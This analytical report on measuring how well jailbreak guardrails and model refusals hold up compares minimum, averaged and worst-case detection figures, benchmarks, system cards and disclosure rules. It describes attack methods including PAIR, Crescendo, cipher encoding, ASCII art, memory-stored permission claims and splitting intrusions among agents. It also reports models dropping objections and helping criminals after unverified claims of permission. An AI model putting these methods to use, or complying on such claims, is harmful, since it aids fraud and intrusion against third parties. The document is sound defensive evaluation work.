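The two kinds of price put the models in the same order but not the areas. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for Grok in cyber, its cheapest area. By expected cost, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. Expected cost discounts jailbreaks that are near-copies or that only just reach 75%, so many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been of these kinds.

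The announcement also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area tested. The full report doesn't support this. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one area, and it found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how the imagined attacker works. Without the quick first check, the cost for Grok in chemistry rises from $102 to $719, and for Gemini in cyber from $581 to about $6,200. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has its tools, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

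The judge missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks, which may have affected the biology results. If that miss rate applied to an attack that worked on every biology request, the attack's measured success rate would be about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate can't be the same for every attack, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the table.

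FAR.AI tested each model through its public interface, with whatever filters the company runs, so the results don't separate the effect of a guardrail from that of the model's own refusals. But *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, attributes the largest improvements in robustness to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, and only small improvements to more capable models.

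The largest gap in the test is that every attack was static, with follow-up messages fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target because running them at this scale would have cost too much. A price above $14,200 therefore applies to an attacker who searches through this collection of techniques, and it isn't a lower limit on the cost of an adaptive attack such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

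## The argument for reporting the minimum and the objections to it

The case for reporting a guardrail's lowest result comes from computer security, where testers usually judge a system by its weakest point. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers choose their attack method.
2. They can find a method that the guardrail stops poorly.
3. One success is enough to cause the harm.
4. The tested methods include some that are close to the best available.
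5. Therefore, the lowest detection rate is the best single guide to how much protection the guardrail gives.

Suppose a share q_k of attackers use method k, and the guardrail detects a share d_k of those attacks. The guardrail then stops this share of all attacks:

P = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q_K d_K

An equal-weight average assumes that attackers pick methods at random, while the minimum assumes that they all pick the method the guardrail handles worst. P can't be lower than the minimum, whatever mix of the tested methods attackers use. But this holds only for single attempts, because an attacker who tries several methods has a better chance of getting past the guardrail.

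Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how far apart these assumptions can be. They ran PAIR in 9 settings and bijection learning, which hides a request in an invented code, in 36. They targeted small open models without guardrails and used the same 100 objectives in every setting. The table shows the share of objectives on which the attack failed, calculated from their success rates.

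| Attack and target model | Average over settings | Most successful setting | All settings failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 31% | 12% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 48.4% | 25% | 7% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 84.1% | 19% | 0% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 48% | 15% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 83% | 57% |

The first column of figures applies to an attacker who picks a setting at random, the second to one who knows the best setting, and the third to one who can try every setting on each objective. If attackers can keep trying, the premises support reporting the per-objective worst case rather than the per-method minimum.

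### What real attackers choose

The best recent evidence comes from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, which recovered prompt logs from the computers of people using AI coding assistants for crime. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that most of these people used no encoding or other sophisticated technique. They usually just said they had permission, and the model complied.

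When the operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send messages to millions of old addresses, the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" but dropped its objection after he claimed that the recipients were former users of his site. Another attacker wrote a claim of permission into the assistant's permanent memory, so it applied to every later session. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, so each received only a small, harmless-looking task. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

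Other sources also suggest that simple methods are common. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51.0% of attack conversations relied on impersonation or fiction. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues write in *Attack Atlas* (2024), based on experience at IBM, that defenders should prioritize likely and severe attacks because real attackers prefer simple, low-effort ones. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify a real attacker using gradient-based methods.

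One objection to the first premise is that if most attackers use whatever attack is easiest, an average weighted by real traffic should predict incidents better than the minimum does.

The Talos logs can't supply the weights for such an average, because Biasini doesn't report how often attackers used each method. The logs also mostly show failures of models' own refusals, not of separate guardrails. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos found the logs because the attackers had exposed them by mistake, so more careful attackers, who may also use more careful methods, are probably missing from them.

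A more basic problem is that the mix of attacks depends on the defence. The attackers in the logs had little reason to try anything elaborate when claiming to have permission worked. People who face stronger filters behave differently. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. So weights based on last year's traffic may be wrong soon after an operator installs a better guardrail.

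Some attackers give up on a well-defended system. When a model refused to help one Spanish-speaking attacker probe Telegram apps, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The refusal kept the first model's provider from being involved, but it didn't protect the apps.

The attack method used most often can also be the one that guardrails detect least often. Young tested ten guardrails on 28 harmful requests framed as corporate business, including security testing, which resembles the claims of permission in the Talos logs. The guardrails flagged only 3.2% of these requests on average, compared with 43.1% of jailbreaks collected from the internet. If four fifths of a service's attackers used business framing and the rest used the internet jailbreaks, the traffic-weighted detection rate would be 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 43.1, or about 11%. An equal-weight average would be 23%,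 so weighting by traffic would bring the score closer to the minimum of 3.2%.

Twenty-eight prompts written for a study are weak evidence about real attacks. An authorised security tester might also send the same words as a criminal, which Biasini told Axios puts models "in a tough spot". A guardrail could raise its detection rate on such requests by flagging all of them, but it would then also block legitimate security work.

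### Whether attackers can find the weak method

Researchers publish jailbreaks, and users share them online, so an attacker often starts with a list of candidates. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, found that non-experts could learn which of 70 known jailbreaks worked best on a given model, with average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open models. FAR.AI also used random search to find universal jailbreaks cheaply on two of its four main models.

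Attackers may still know only some of the methods in a test. Suppose a guardrail detects 95% of attacks from each of nine methods and 10% from a tenth. Each attacker knows a random selection of the ten and uses the most effective method they know.

| Methods each attacker knows | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% |
| 3 | 69.5% |
| 5 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 10% |

The average is the right score for attackers who know only one of the ten methods, while the minimum is right for those who know all ten. Most real attackers probably know more than one but not all of them, but a popular forum post could quickly teach many of them more methods, which would make the minimum a closer estimate.

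Searching for an attack that works can also get the attacker caught. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) excludes closed models partly because submitting harmful queries often got accounts suspended. Shukla and colleagues note that trying every known jailbreak on a large set of queries would risk detection.

Account suspensions make a search harder. If only one of 100 methods works and the attacker tries them in random order, the attacker will fail 49.5 times on average before finding it. If the operator suspends an account after five blocked prompts, the attacker would need about ten accounts, while someone who copies the successful method from a forum would need only one.

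Suspensions matter less to attackers who don't pay for their accounts. Axios reports that some of the people in the Talos logs appeared to be using stolen company accounts and access tokens. If a guardrail is free to download, an attacker can test methods on a private copy, where the operator can't see the failed attempts.

Sharing a jailbreak also reveals it to the defender, who may be able to block it quickly. The second premise is therefore strongest for downloadable guardrails and published attacks, and weakest for a private filter whose operator monitors accounts and updates the filter often. It is hard to say how much monitoring helps, because the suspensions in *A Coin Flip for Safety* show that providers act, but not how often they catch someone trying to avoid detection.

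### Whether one success is enough

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that protecting against every attack makes sense in high-assurance settings but is the wrong model for financial crime against two billion internet users. Criminals who attack in bulk must make a profit on average. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of a bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password. An attacker who knew the name could get into that account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

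A similar calculation applies to a guardrail on a service that scammers use to write messages. Suppose they make 100,000 requests a year, and each request that gets through causes $20 of damage. The guardrail detects 90% of the 99,000 requests that use common methods and 10% of the 1,000 that use a weak spot.

- Common methods: 99,000 × 0.10 × $20 = $198,000
- Weak spot: 1,000 × 0.90 × $20 = $18,000

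Raising detection of the common methods from 90% to 95% would prevent $99,000 of damage, compared with $16,000 for raising detection at the weak spot from 10% to 90%. The operator should work on the common methods first, but going by the minimum of 10% would lead them to start with the weak spot.

However, a jailbreak is often easier to reuse than a dog's name. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take effort for each victim from scalable attacks, where the total effort hardly depends on the number of victims. A jailbreak template is closer to a scalable attack. If half of the scammers learned to use the weak spot, the total damage would rise from $216,000 to $1 million. An operator who relies on a traffic-weighted average therefore has to keep updating the weights.

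The calculation changes when a single success could cause a catastrophe. Suppose five people each try ten methods once, and the guardrail detects nine of the methods 95% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the guardrail has a 0.95⁹ × 0.10, or 6%, chance of detecting all ten of a person's attempts, so each person has a 94% chance of getting through. Suppose anyone who gets through has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The table compares two possible improvements.

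| Guardrail | Average detection rate | Chance that one person gets through | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 86.5% | 94% | $468 million |
| Nine strong results raised from 95% to 99% | 90.1% | 91% | $454 million |
| Weak result raised from 10% to 95% | 95.0% | 40% | $201 million |

Fixing the weak result prevents about 19 times as much expected damage as improving all nine others. The dollar figures are invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on them.

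The last row also shows the limits of the minimum. A guardrail with a 95% detection rate on every method lets 40% of these people through, because each of them has ten chances. For rare, severe misuse, the per-objective worst case is more relevant.

The third premise isn't literally true of most catastrophes, since someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, as well as materials and skill. But needing many answers can make a method that the guardrail rarely detects even more important. If an attacker needs eight answers and has one try at each, the chance of getting all eight with a method detected 10% of the time is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With a method detected 95% of the time, the chance is practically zero.

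The number of harmful requests can also be a poor guide to the amount of harm. One French-speaking attacker in Biasini's report used AI to help build a tool for stealing passwords and access keys, gave it a list of 9,180 internet hosts, and collected data from 54 targets. In another case, a model objected to helping with denial-of-service attacks only after the attacker had built the tools. A few missed requests can enable a large crime, so an operator of a coding assistant shouldn't treat every miss as a small, separate loss.

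### When the tested attacks are too weak or too strong

A minimum over weak attacks still flatters a guardrail. PIGuard's would have been 100% if Nasr and colleagues had used only their fixed attack.

Putting a strong method on the list doesn't guarantee a strong test either. In the experiments by Maple and colleagues, bijection learning achieved 81% of objectives on Mistral-7B in its best setting, but none in 15 of the 36 settings. A tester who chose one of those 15 would have recorded perfect resistance. For the fourth premise to be credible, testers need to report how they chose the settings, including how many they tried.

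At the other extreme, an attack can be so effective that every product fails. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%. The headline's worst-case claim covers every model, so it is a good reason for caution but doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

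ASCII art creates the same problem in *BELLS-O*, where it got past nearly every guardrail. Ranking by the minimum would put most products near the bottom and could favor the two that reacted to the format.

A failure that all products share is still useful information, because an operator can learn from it that buying a different guardrail won't solve the problem and that the service may need another defence, such as rejecting ASCII art before it reaches the model. The tester can report the shared failure separately and compare the products on their lowest result among the remaining methods. Alternatively, the tester can compare the budgets an attacker needs to defeat each product.

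### Errors and exotic attacks

The minimum depends on one method, so a mistake about that method can determine the whole score. Automated judges make such mistakes more often for some attacks than for others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several judges with human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. Another automated judge had already marked all of the responses as harmful, so they were probably harder to classify than a typical sample.

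The judge's errors especially inflated the results of Best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 small variations of a prompt. Each variation gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a success. A report that gives only the minimum might present Best-of-N as the guardrail's worst weakness when most of its successes were false.

Per-objective results have the same problem. A judge that wrongly counted just 1% of failures as successes would record a false success on about 30% of objectives over 36 settings. Such errors could explain some of the difference between the last two columns in the table from Maple and colleagues.

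This is a reason to check the lowest result by hand rather than return to the average. The average includes the same errors but spreads them over more methods, so people may not notice them. Checking one method also takes much less work than checking all of them.

An attack can also be real but irrelevant to a particular application. Rawat and colleagues note that if an application accepts only short English sentences, a defence against Base64 or Morse code may be redundant. Its operator should take the minimum over attacks that the application could actually receive. But the operator shouldn't leave out an attack just because it is unlikely. Rawat and colleagues argue on ethical and regulatory grounds that unlikely but severe attacks still need testing.

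### Patching the worst result

Developers judged by the minimum have a reason to improve detection of one attack method and neglect the others. If GPT-5.2 caught all the ASCII art in *BELLS-O*'s in-house test, its lowest result there would rise from 11.6% to 88.8% without improvement on anything else. If every other result rose to 99% instead, the minimum would stay at 11.6%.

The first of these changes is arguably more valuable, if it is genuine. But a developer could get most of the benefit by memorising the test prompts or blocking everything that looks like ASCII art. Testers can discourage this by keeping some variants of each attack secret and including harmless prompts in the same format.

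Judging developers by the average creates the opposite incentive. They can ignore the attack method with the worst score and gain points on methods where the score is easier to raise. Publishing the result for each method reduces both problems, because readers can see which results changed.

### A filter that blocks everything

A guardrail that flags every prompt gets a perfect score on both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so the minimum of the two is also perfect. This guardrail would be useless because it also flags everything harmless users write. The argument for reporting the minimum can't rule it out, since none of the premises are about harmless users.

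Lakera Guard is a less extreme example. In *BELLS-O*, it detected 95.3% of jailbreaks but had a false-positive rate of 81.9%, so it was only 13 percentage points more likely to flag a harmful prompt than a harmless one. If its detection rate were 95.3% on every method, its minimum would look excellent despite the false positives.

Any reported minimum therefore needs a false-positive rate from the same threshold, ideally one that is equal for all the guardrails compared.

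A worst case is harder to justify for the false-positive rate, because ordinary users, unlike attackers, don't look for the inputs a guardrail handles worst. An average over realistic harmless traffic usually describes their experience better. Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-positive rate comes from harmless requests in jailbreak form, which are probably rare on most services. Its rate was 14.4% in the prompt-injection tests by Waibl and colleagues. But if a guardrail mostly blocks one group of legitimate users, such as security researchers, the operator should look at that group separately.

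### Which figure suits which decision

The most useful figure for choosing a filter for ordinary traffic is the detection rate weighted by the attacks the service expects, with every candidate set to the same false-positive rate. Together, the two rates estimate how many harmful requests will get through and how many users the filter will annoy. If the buyer doesn't know the mix of attacks, trying several plausible mixes is safer than assuming every method is equally common. The minimum is useful here as a warning of what could happen if attackers changed methods.

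The per-method minimum works well as a pass mark for approving a release. Suppose a guardrail detects 90% of attacks from each of ten methods, and a new version detects 95% on nine of them but only 50% on the tenth. The average rises from 90% to 90.5%, so a rule based on the average would approve the new version. A rule requiring at least 80% detection on every method would reject it. Such a rule needs enough trials per method to distinguish a real drop from chance. It also needs a limit on false positives, so that developers can't pass by blocking more of everything.

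Neither figure is enough to argue that a system prevents catastrophic misuse. The per-objective worst case is a better starting point because it accounts for attackers who try several methods. But it is only an upper limit on robustness, and it doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs or how much harm would follow.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to fill that gap with what they call an uplift model:

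1. Estimate the risk if the AI system didn't exist, based on how long it would take a novice to cause the harm by other means and how many novices would be willing to spend that time.
2. Estimate the risk with the system available, using safeguard tests to work out how much time an attacker would have to spend getting past its defences.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second to find the risk that the system adds.

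Neither an average nor a minimum detection rate fits directly into this calculation. A guardrail that detects 99% of attempts adds little delay if an attacker can make a thousand attempts in an hour, while one that detects 90% could add weeks if the attacker loses an account with every blocked attempt. Tests that support a claim about catastrophic misuse therefore need to record the attackers' time, skill and help, as well as whether they succeeded.

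## What developers, evaluators and regulators publish

A buyer cannot judge a guardrail from its published headline figure alone. The most useful additional details are the result for each attack method, the number of turns, the attacker's budget and the false-positive rate. None of the six publications compared below gives all four for both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

### Benchmarks with a column for each attack

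HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, helped establish the practice of listing results by attack method. HarmBench's main table has a row for each model and a column for each attack, such as PAIR or TAP, so a reader can find the attack that works best on a given model. According to Conley and Chang, HarmBench covers 510 harmful objectives and 33 target models, and all its tests are single-turn.

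JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 objectives, but it records how many queries an attack needed. It also includes 100 harmless requests on the same themes, so testers can see whether a defence blocks those too.

| Publication | Results by attack method | Turns | Attacker's budget | Harmless prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Yes | Single | Set separately for each method | No |
| JailbreakBench | Yes | Single | Number of queries | Yes |
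| Chang and colleagues | Yes | Single | Saved prompts | Yes |
| Artificial Analysis | No, by dataset | Single | Fixed prompts | Yes |
| LatticeFlow AI | No | Single | Fixed prompts | Yes |
| Conley and Chang | Yes, by strategy or template | Both, kept apart | About five attacks per conversation | No |

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is much larger than the two academic benchmarks. Conley and Chang report that it has more than 43,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm and that versions 1.0 and 1.1 test only single-turn exchanges. A breakdown by category of harm shows which subjects a system handles badly but not which attack methods work, so a buyer can't use it to find a weakness to Base64 or role play.

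*Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis that Conley and Chang cite, found that scores for resisting fixed attacks correlate closely with a model's general ability, while scores for resisting attacks that change during the test correlate with it much less. An average of the two could therefore improve from one model to the next mainly because the newer model is more capable, which is another reason to keep fixed and adaptive tests separate.

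### Tests of guardrails

The paper on GuardrailAgent by Chang and colleagues comes closest to what a buyer needs. It has ten columns of results, which it divides into attacks that don't depend on the target model, such as AIM and Base64, and attacks that do, such as TAP and PAIR. A reader can work out the per-method minimum for each of the three target models:

| Target model | Overall detection | Lowest detection rate, on PAIR |
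|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 93.9% | 75.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 93.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 94.0% | 70.0% |

The overall rates differ by less than a point and the minimums by almost seven, but even the larger difference could be due to chance. All three PAIR rates correspond to whole numbers out of 160, so each model was probably tested on 160 prompts, which would give each rate a margin of error of about 7 points.

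The minimum detection rate across attack types also helps operators compare products. Meta's PromptGuard detected 53.5% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, and OpenAI's moderation filter detected 39.6%. Neither caught any of the Base64 prompts, so both are unsuitable for an operator who expects encoded attacks, regardless of their average detection rates.

GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of about 1,000 harmless prompts, 100 of which used role play. If all the false alarms were on role-play prompts, the false-positive rate for those prompts would be about 16%. A separate figure for them would be more useful than the overall rate, because attackers also commonly use role play.

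Artificial Analysis publishes detection and false-alarm figures for each dataset alongside its average F1. It also published the instructions it gave each guardrail, so others can repeat the test. All 7,232 items are single prompts, and the testers left the model's reply blank even for guardrails that could have used it. The results therefore don't measure how well these products check responses or conversations. Artificial Analysis's list of what future tests should cover includes multi-turn conversations and tool use.

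The attack test in LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) is single-turn in the sense that matters for Crescendo, although the methodology describes it as a "multi-turn interaction". The first message tells the model to protect a secret code, the second contains the attack, and the third repeats the defence. The attacker writes only the second message, and the guardrail receives only that one.

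Besides its two "system safety" figures, LatticeFlow AI gives one figure for the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail allows. These prompts are a strength of the method because they come from eight datasets covering conversation, coding, agents and other uses. The two conversation datasets include eight languages. Under the sampling rules, the eight datasets supply about 5,400 prompts in total.

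A single average still hides differences between the eight datasets. If each dataset counts equally, a guardrail that allows every prompt in seven of them but wrongly blocks 8% of the eighth scores 99%. A company that sells a coding assistant would want to see the score for the coding dataset separately.

Some vendors use a weighted score instead. Lakera's *DeepSeek-V3 Risk Report* rates a model from 0 to 100, where 100 means every attack succeeded. The overall score is a weighted average across attack categories. A buyer needs the weights to know how much a complete failure in one category could add to the score.

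### System cards

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model that describes how they tested it. Guardrails are only one part of the systems covered, so a reader has to check whether a result applies to the model alone or to the model with its filters.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Fable has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters for approved users. The card reports results separately for harmful single prompts, harmless single prompts and multi-turn tests. Mythos gave undesirable answers to harmful single prompts somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but performed about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests. A pooled score would not show this difference.

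These tests measure the behaviour of Mythos, not Fable's filters. Other sections of the card describe the filters for cyber misuse, the harms they block, and internal and external attempts to get past them. Running the same attacks on both versions and publishing both success rates would show how much protection the filters add.

Anthropic also reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The strength of this worst-case claim depends on how long the testers searched and what access they had. In the card's summary, Anthropic describes false positives only by comparison with other models. Fable 5.1's filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic accepted some blocking of harmless cyber work as a safety margin.

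Anthropic's next release again had two versions of one model, with stronger safeguards on Fable (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new system card also appears to have the same main chapters on cyber, safeguards and agents, judging by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Stable headings make it easier to find the same test in two cards, but the test may have changed. For example, Anthropic updated the tracking and surveillance part of its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5. After such a change, a fair comparison requires running the older model on the new test too.

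OpenAI's headings have been less consistent. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had one section on "static" jailbreaks and another on "multiturn" ones. These labels overlap, since a scripted conversation is both static and multi-turn. In October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed only multi-turn tests under jailbreaks. Nineteen days later, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a single section called "Jailbreaks".

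OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included a large section on safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, places the card's material on jailbreak robustness in two parts of that section. Different headings make it harder to follow one result from model to model, but they don't prove that OpenAI dropped a test.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside test of the same model, shows why results should also be reported separately for each layer of defence. It compares versions of the model with different biological safeguards. In a test that asked for help evading screening, an early version with the separate classifiers switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request both before and after the fix.

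If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have recorded a perfect score on this test throughout and missed the problem. The classifiers had been doing nearly all of the blocking, so any attack that got past them would have met little further resistance. The early result is also good news for a guardrail buyer, because it shows that the classifiers stopped these requests with almost no help.

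### Single figures in the news

Some results reach the public as one number with little context. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted US export controls.

This result covers one attack method, which is better than an average over unnamed ones. But Anthropic had just built a classifier to stop that method, so the figure shows that the classifier worked and reveals little about other attacks. The figure also omits the number of attempts allowed, which matters because an attacker who can try many variations may need only one that gets through.

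A month later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure covers all blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If the filter had blocked 1,000 requests a day, it would now block about 150, but a reader can't tell how many of the other 850 were harmless. Detection rates on the same attacks before and after the change would show how many more attacks, if any, the filter now misses.

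Reporting results at two budgets, as in the tests of Gemini 4 Argon described earlier, would take little more space than these figures do.

### What the rules require

Conley and Chang reviewed the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (the US standards agency), its supplement on generative AI, its forthcoming profile on AI and cybersecurity, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act. They conclude that these texts call for adversarial or robustness testing but don't specify whether it should be single-turn or multi-turn, how to divide the results by strategy, or how to mark results that come from few attacks.

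Their reading fits the general form of these texts. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance on managing risk. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Conley and Chang say it takes effect in December 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is more relevant to chat models than Article 15. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. It doesn't specify attack methods, a number of turns or a budget. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for safety measures robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, but sets no minimum detection rate.

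These rules affect what companies publish. Anthropic describes its procedures for meeting the Code and a Californian transparency law in a separate compliance framework, under which it also hires outside evaluators. But requiring companies to test and document their models doesn't by itself prevent them from combining the results of 2,000 fixed prompts and 50 conversations in one figure.

Regulators have good reason to be vague about attacks, because a law that had named the most effective jailbreaks of 2023 would now require tests that almost every guardrail passes. Disclosure rules would go out of date more slowly. A regulator could require companies to state each attack method, its number of turns, its budget and the number of items, and let testers choose the methods.

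### Cisco's three recommendations

Conley and Chang make three proposals of this kind for organisations that deploy models:

1. Publish the attack success rate for each family of multi-turn strategies with every model release.
2. Test each release on the three attack templates and the three types of content with the highest success rates, and hold it for review if any of the six gets worse by more than 3 percentage points.
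3. Review any model by hand if its single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points.

Reporting a separate success rate for each family of attacks would give buyers the breakdown that a pooled score lacks, but each family needs enough attacks for its rate to be useful. If Cisco divided its 466 or so multi-turn attacks per model evenly among five families, each family would have about 93, and a success rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 9 points. In their report, Conley and Chang leave out a sixth family of strategies because it had too few attacks per model, and they warn that most of their results for one model and one type of harm come from only five attacks. A success rate based on five attacks can only be a multiple of 20%.

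The 3-point threshold in the second proposal is too strict for samples of the likely size. Conley and Chang chose it because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn result, 2.11 points. But that margin applies to one result from 2,006 prompts. The difference between two such results, one for each release, has a margin of 2.11 × √2, or about 2.98 points, so the threshold barely exceeds the margin of error even for a model's overall rate.

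Each template makes up only some of the 2,006 prompts. Suppose one template has 100 prompts, and attacks using it succeed 25% of the time on both the old and the new release. The measured rate would still rise by more than 3 points by chance in roughly 30% of comparisons. If the six results were independent, there would be at least one false warning about 88% of the time. A tester would need about 1,600 prompts per template for each release to bring the margin of error on the difference down to 3 points.

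Reusing the same prompts would reduce this noise, since a prompt that is hard for one release tends to be hard for the next. The developer should then count the prompts that changed from blocked to successful and those that changed the other way, and hold the release if the first count is clearly larger.

A rise of a fixed number of points also matters more when the success rate is low. Three points more than doubles the successful attacks if the rate starts at 2%, but changes little if it starts at 65%. And because the rule only triggers a review when results get worse, a template that succeeded 60% of the time on the last release can do so again without one. Conley and Chang's six examples, such as impersonation and hate speech, also come from the combined results for all 15 models, so a developer should add the attacks that work best on its own model.

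The 15-point threshold avoids the noise problem because sampling error in Cisco's multi-turn results is only about 4 points. Conley and Chang don't derive the number, but any threshold between 15 and 18.7 would flag the same eight of their 15 models, because the smallest gap among those eight is 18.76 points. A threshold of 12 would also have flagged at least Claude Opus 4.6.

The more serious problem is that a system with a small gap can still be unsafe. In the survey of guardrails described earlier, the perplexity filter caught 5.4% of single-turn attacks and no multi-turn ones, so it would pass the rule. Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn success rate of all 15 models, would fail it. The rule is useful for showing that one test can't replace the other, which is mainly how Conley and Chang use it. To approve a release, a developer also needs limits on both the single-turn and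 multi-turn success rates.

None of the three proposals calls for reporting the attacker's budget or a false-positive rate. Leaving out the false-positive rate is understandable in a study of models without filters, but without it a guardrail could satisfy all three proposals by blocking everything.

### A specimen report

A complete report can fit on one page. The example below is for an invented product, Guardrail E. The testers chose 200 harmful objectives and attacked each with six methods. They used a target model trained to comply with every request, so an attack that the guardrail didn't flag counts as a miss. An objective counts as detected only if, on every attempt the budget allowed, the guardrail flagged the attack before any harmful reply reached the attacker.

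| Attack method | Turns | Adaptation | Budget per objective | Objectives | Detection rate (95% interval) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1 | None | 1 prompt | 200 | 98% (95–99%) | 1% |
| Role-play template | 1 | None | 1 prompt | 200 | 95% (91–97%) | 4% |
| Encoded requests | 1 | None | 1 prompt | 200 | 84% (78–88%) | 22% |
| PAIR | 1 | Live, against the guardrail | 90 prompts | 200 | 58% (51–65%) | 6% |
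| Scripted conversation | 5 | None | 1 conversation | 200 | 47% (40–54%) | 3% |
| Crescendo | Up to 10 | Live, against the guardrail | 10 conversations | 200 | 31% (25–38%) | 5% |

Each row's false-positive rate comes from 500 harmless items in the same form as that row's attacks, such as encoded text or long conversations. Every row uses the same threshold. The guardrail flags 22% of harmless encoded text, so part of its 84% detection rate on encoded attacks probably comes from reacting to the encoding.

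The report then gives the summary figures:

| Summary figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Per-method minimum (Crescendo) | 31% |
| Per-objective worst case | 22% (17–28%) |
| Average weighted by expected attacks | 85.3% |
| Average with equal weights | 68.8% |

The third figure weights plain requests at 50%, role play at 25%, Crescendo at 10% and each of the other three at 5%. The weighted average is 0.5 × 98 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.1 × 31 + 0.05 × (84 + 58 + 47) = 85.3%. If a fifth of all attackers switched from plain requests to Crescendo, the average would fall to 71.9%.

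Crescendo failed on 62 of the 200 objectives (31%), the lowest of the six results. At least one other method succeeded on 18 of those 62, which leaves a worst case of 44, or 22%. The interval for the 31% minimum widens to about 23% to 40% when adjusted for choosing the lowest of six results.

A table with all four combinations of turns and adaptation also helps a developer decide what to improve first. The scripted conversation gets past the guardrail more often than PAIR does, even though it never adapts and has only one try. Improving how the guardrail uses the conversation history would probably help more than training it further on single prompts.

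A few lines of text should accompany the tables:

- the versions of the guardrail, the target model and the attacker model, and the date of the test
- whether the attacker saw a score or only whether the guardrail blocked each attempt
- who checked the recorded successes, and how many turned out to be false
- the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, per message and per conversation

Testers can report results for a second attempt limit without running new tests. If Guardrail E stopped 66% of the first Crescendo conversations, readers would know that an attacker usually fails with one attempt but succeeds within ten.

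### Cost and the risk of helping attackers

The two adaptive methods, PAIR and Crescendo, account for about 96% of the maximum number of attack messages. The three kinds of fixed prompt require at most 600 messages, the scripts 1,000, PAIR 18,000 and Crescendo 20,000, not counting questions that Crescendo withdraws and rewords. Both adaptive methods send fewer messages when they succeed early. A vendor can reuse the fixed prompts for every product and release, but has to run the adaptive attacks again each time.

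The table implies 374 misses, and a person who spent five minutes checking each one would need about 31 hours. A company selling a security product can spare that time more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free classifier.

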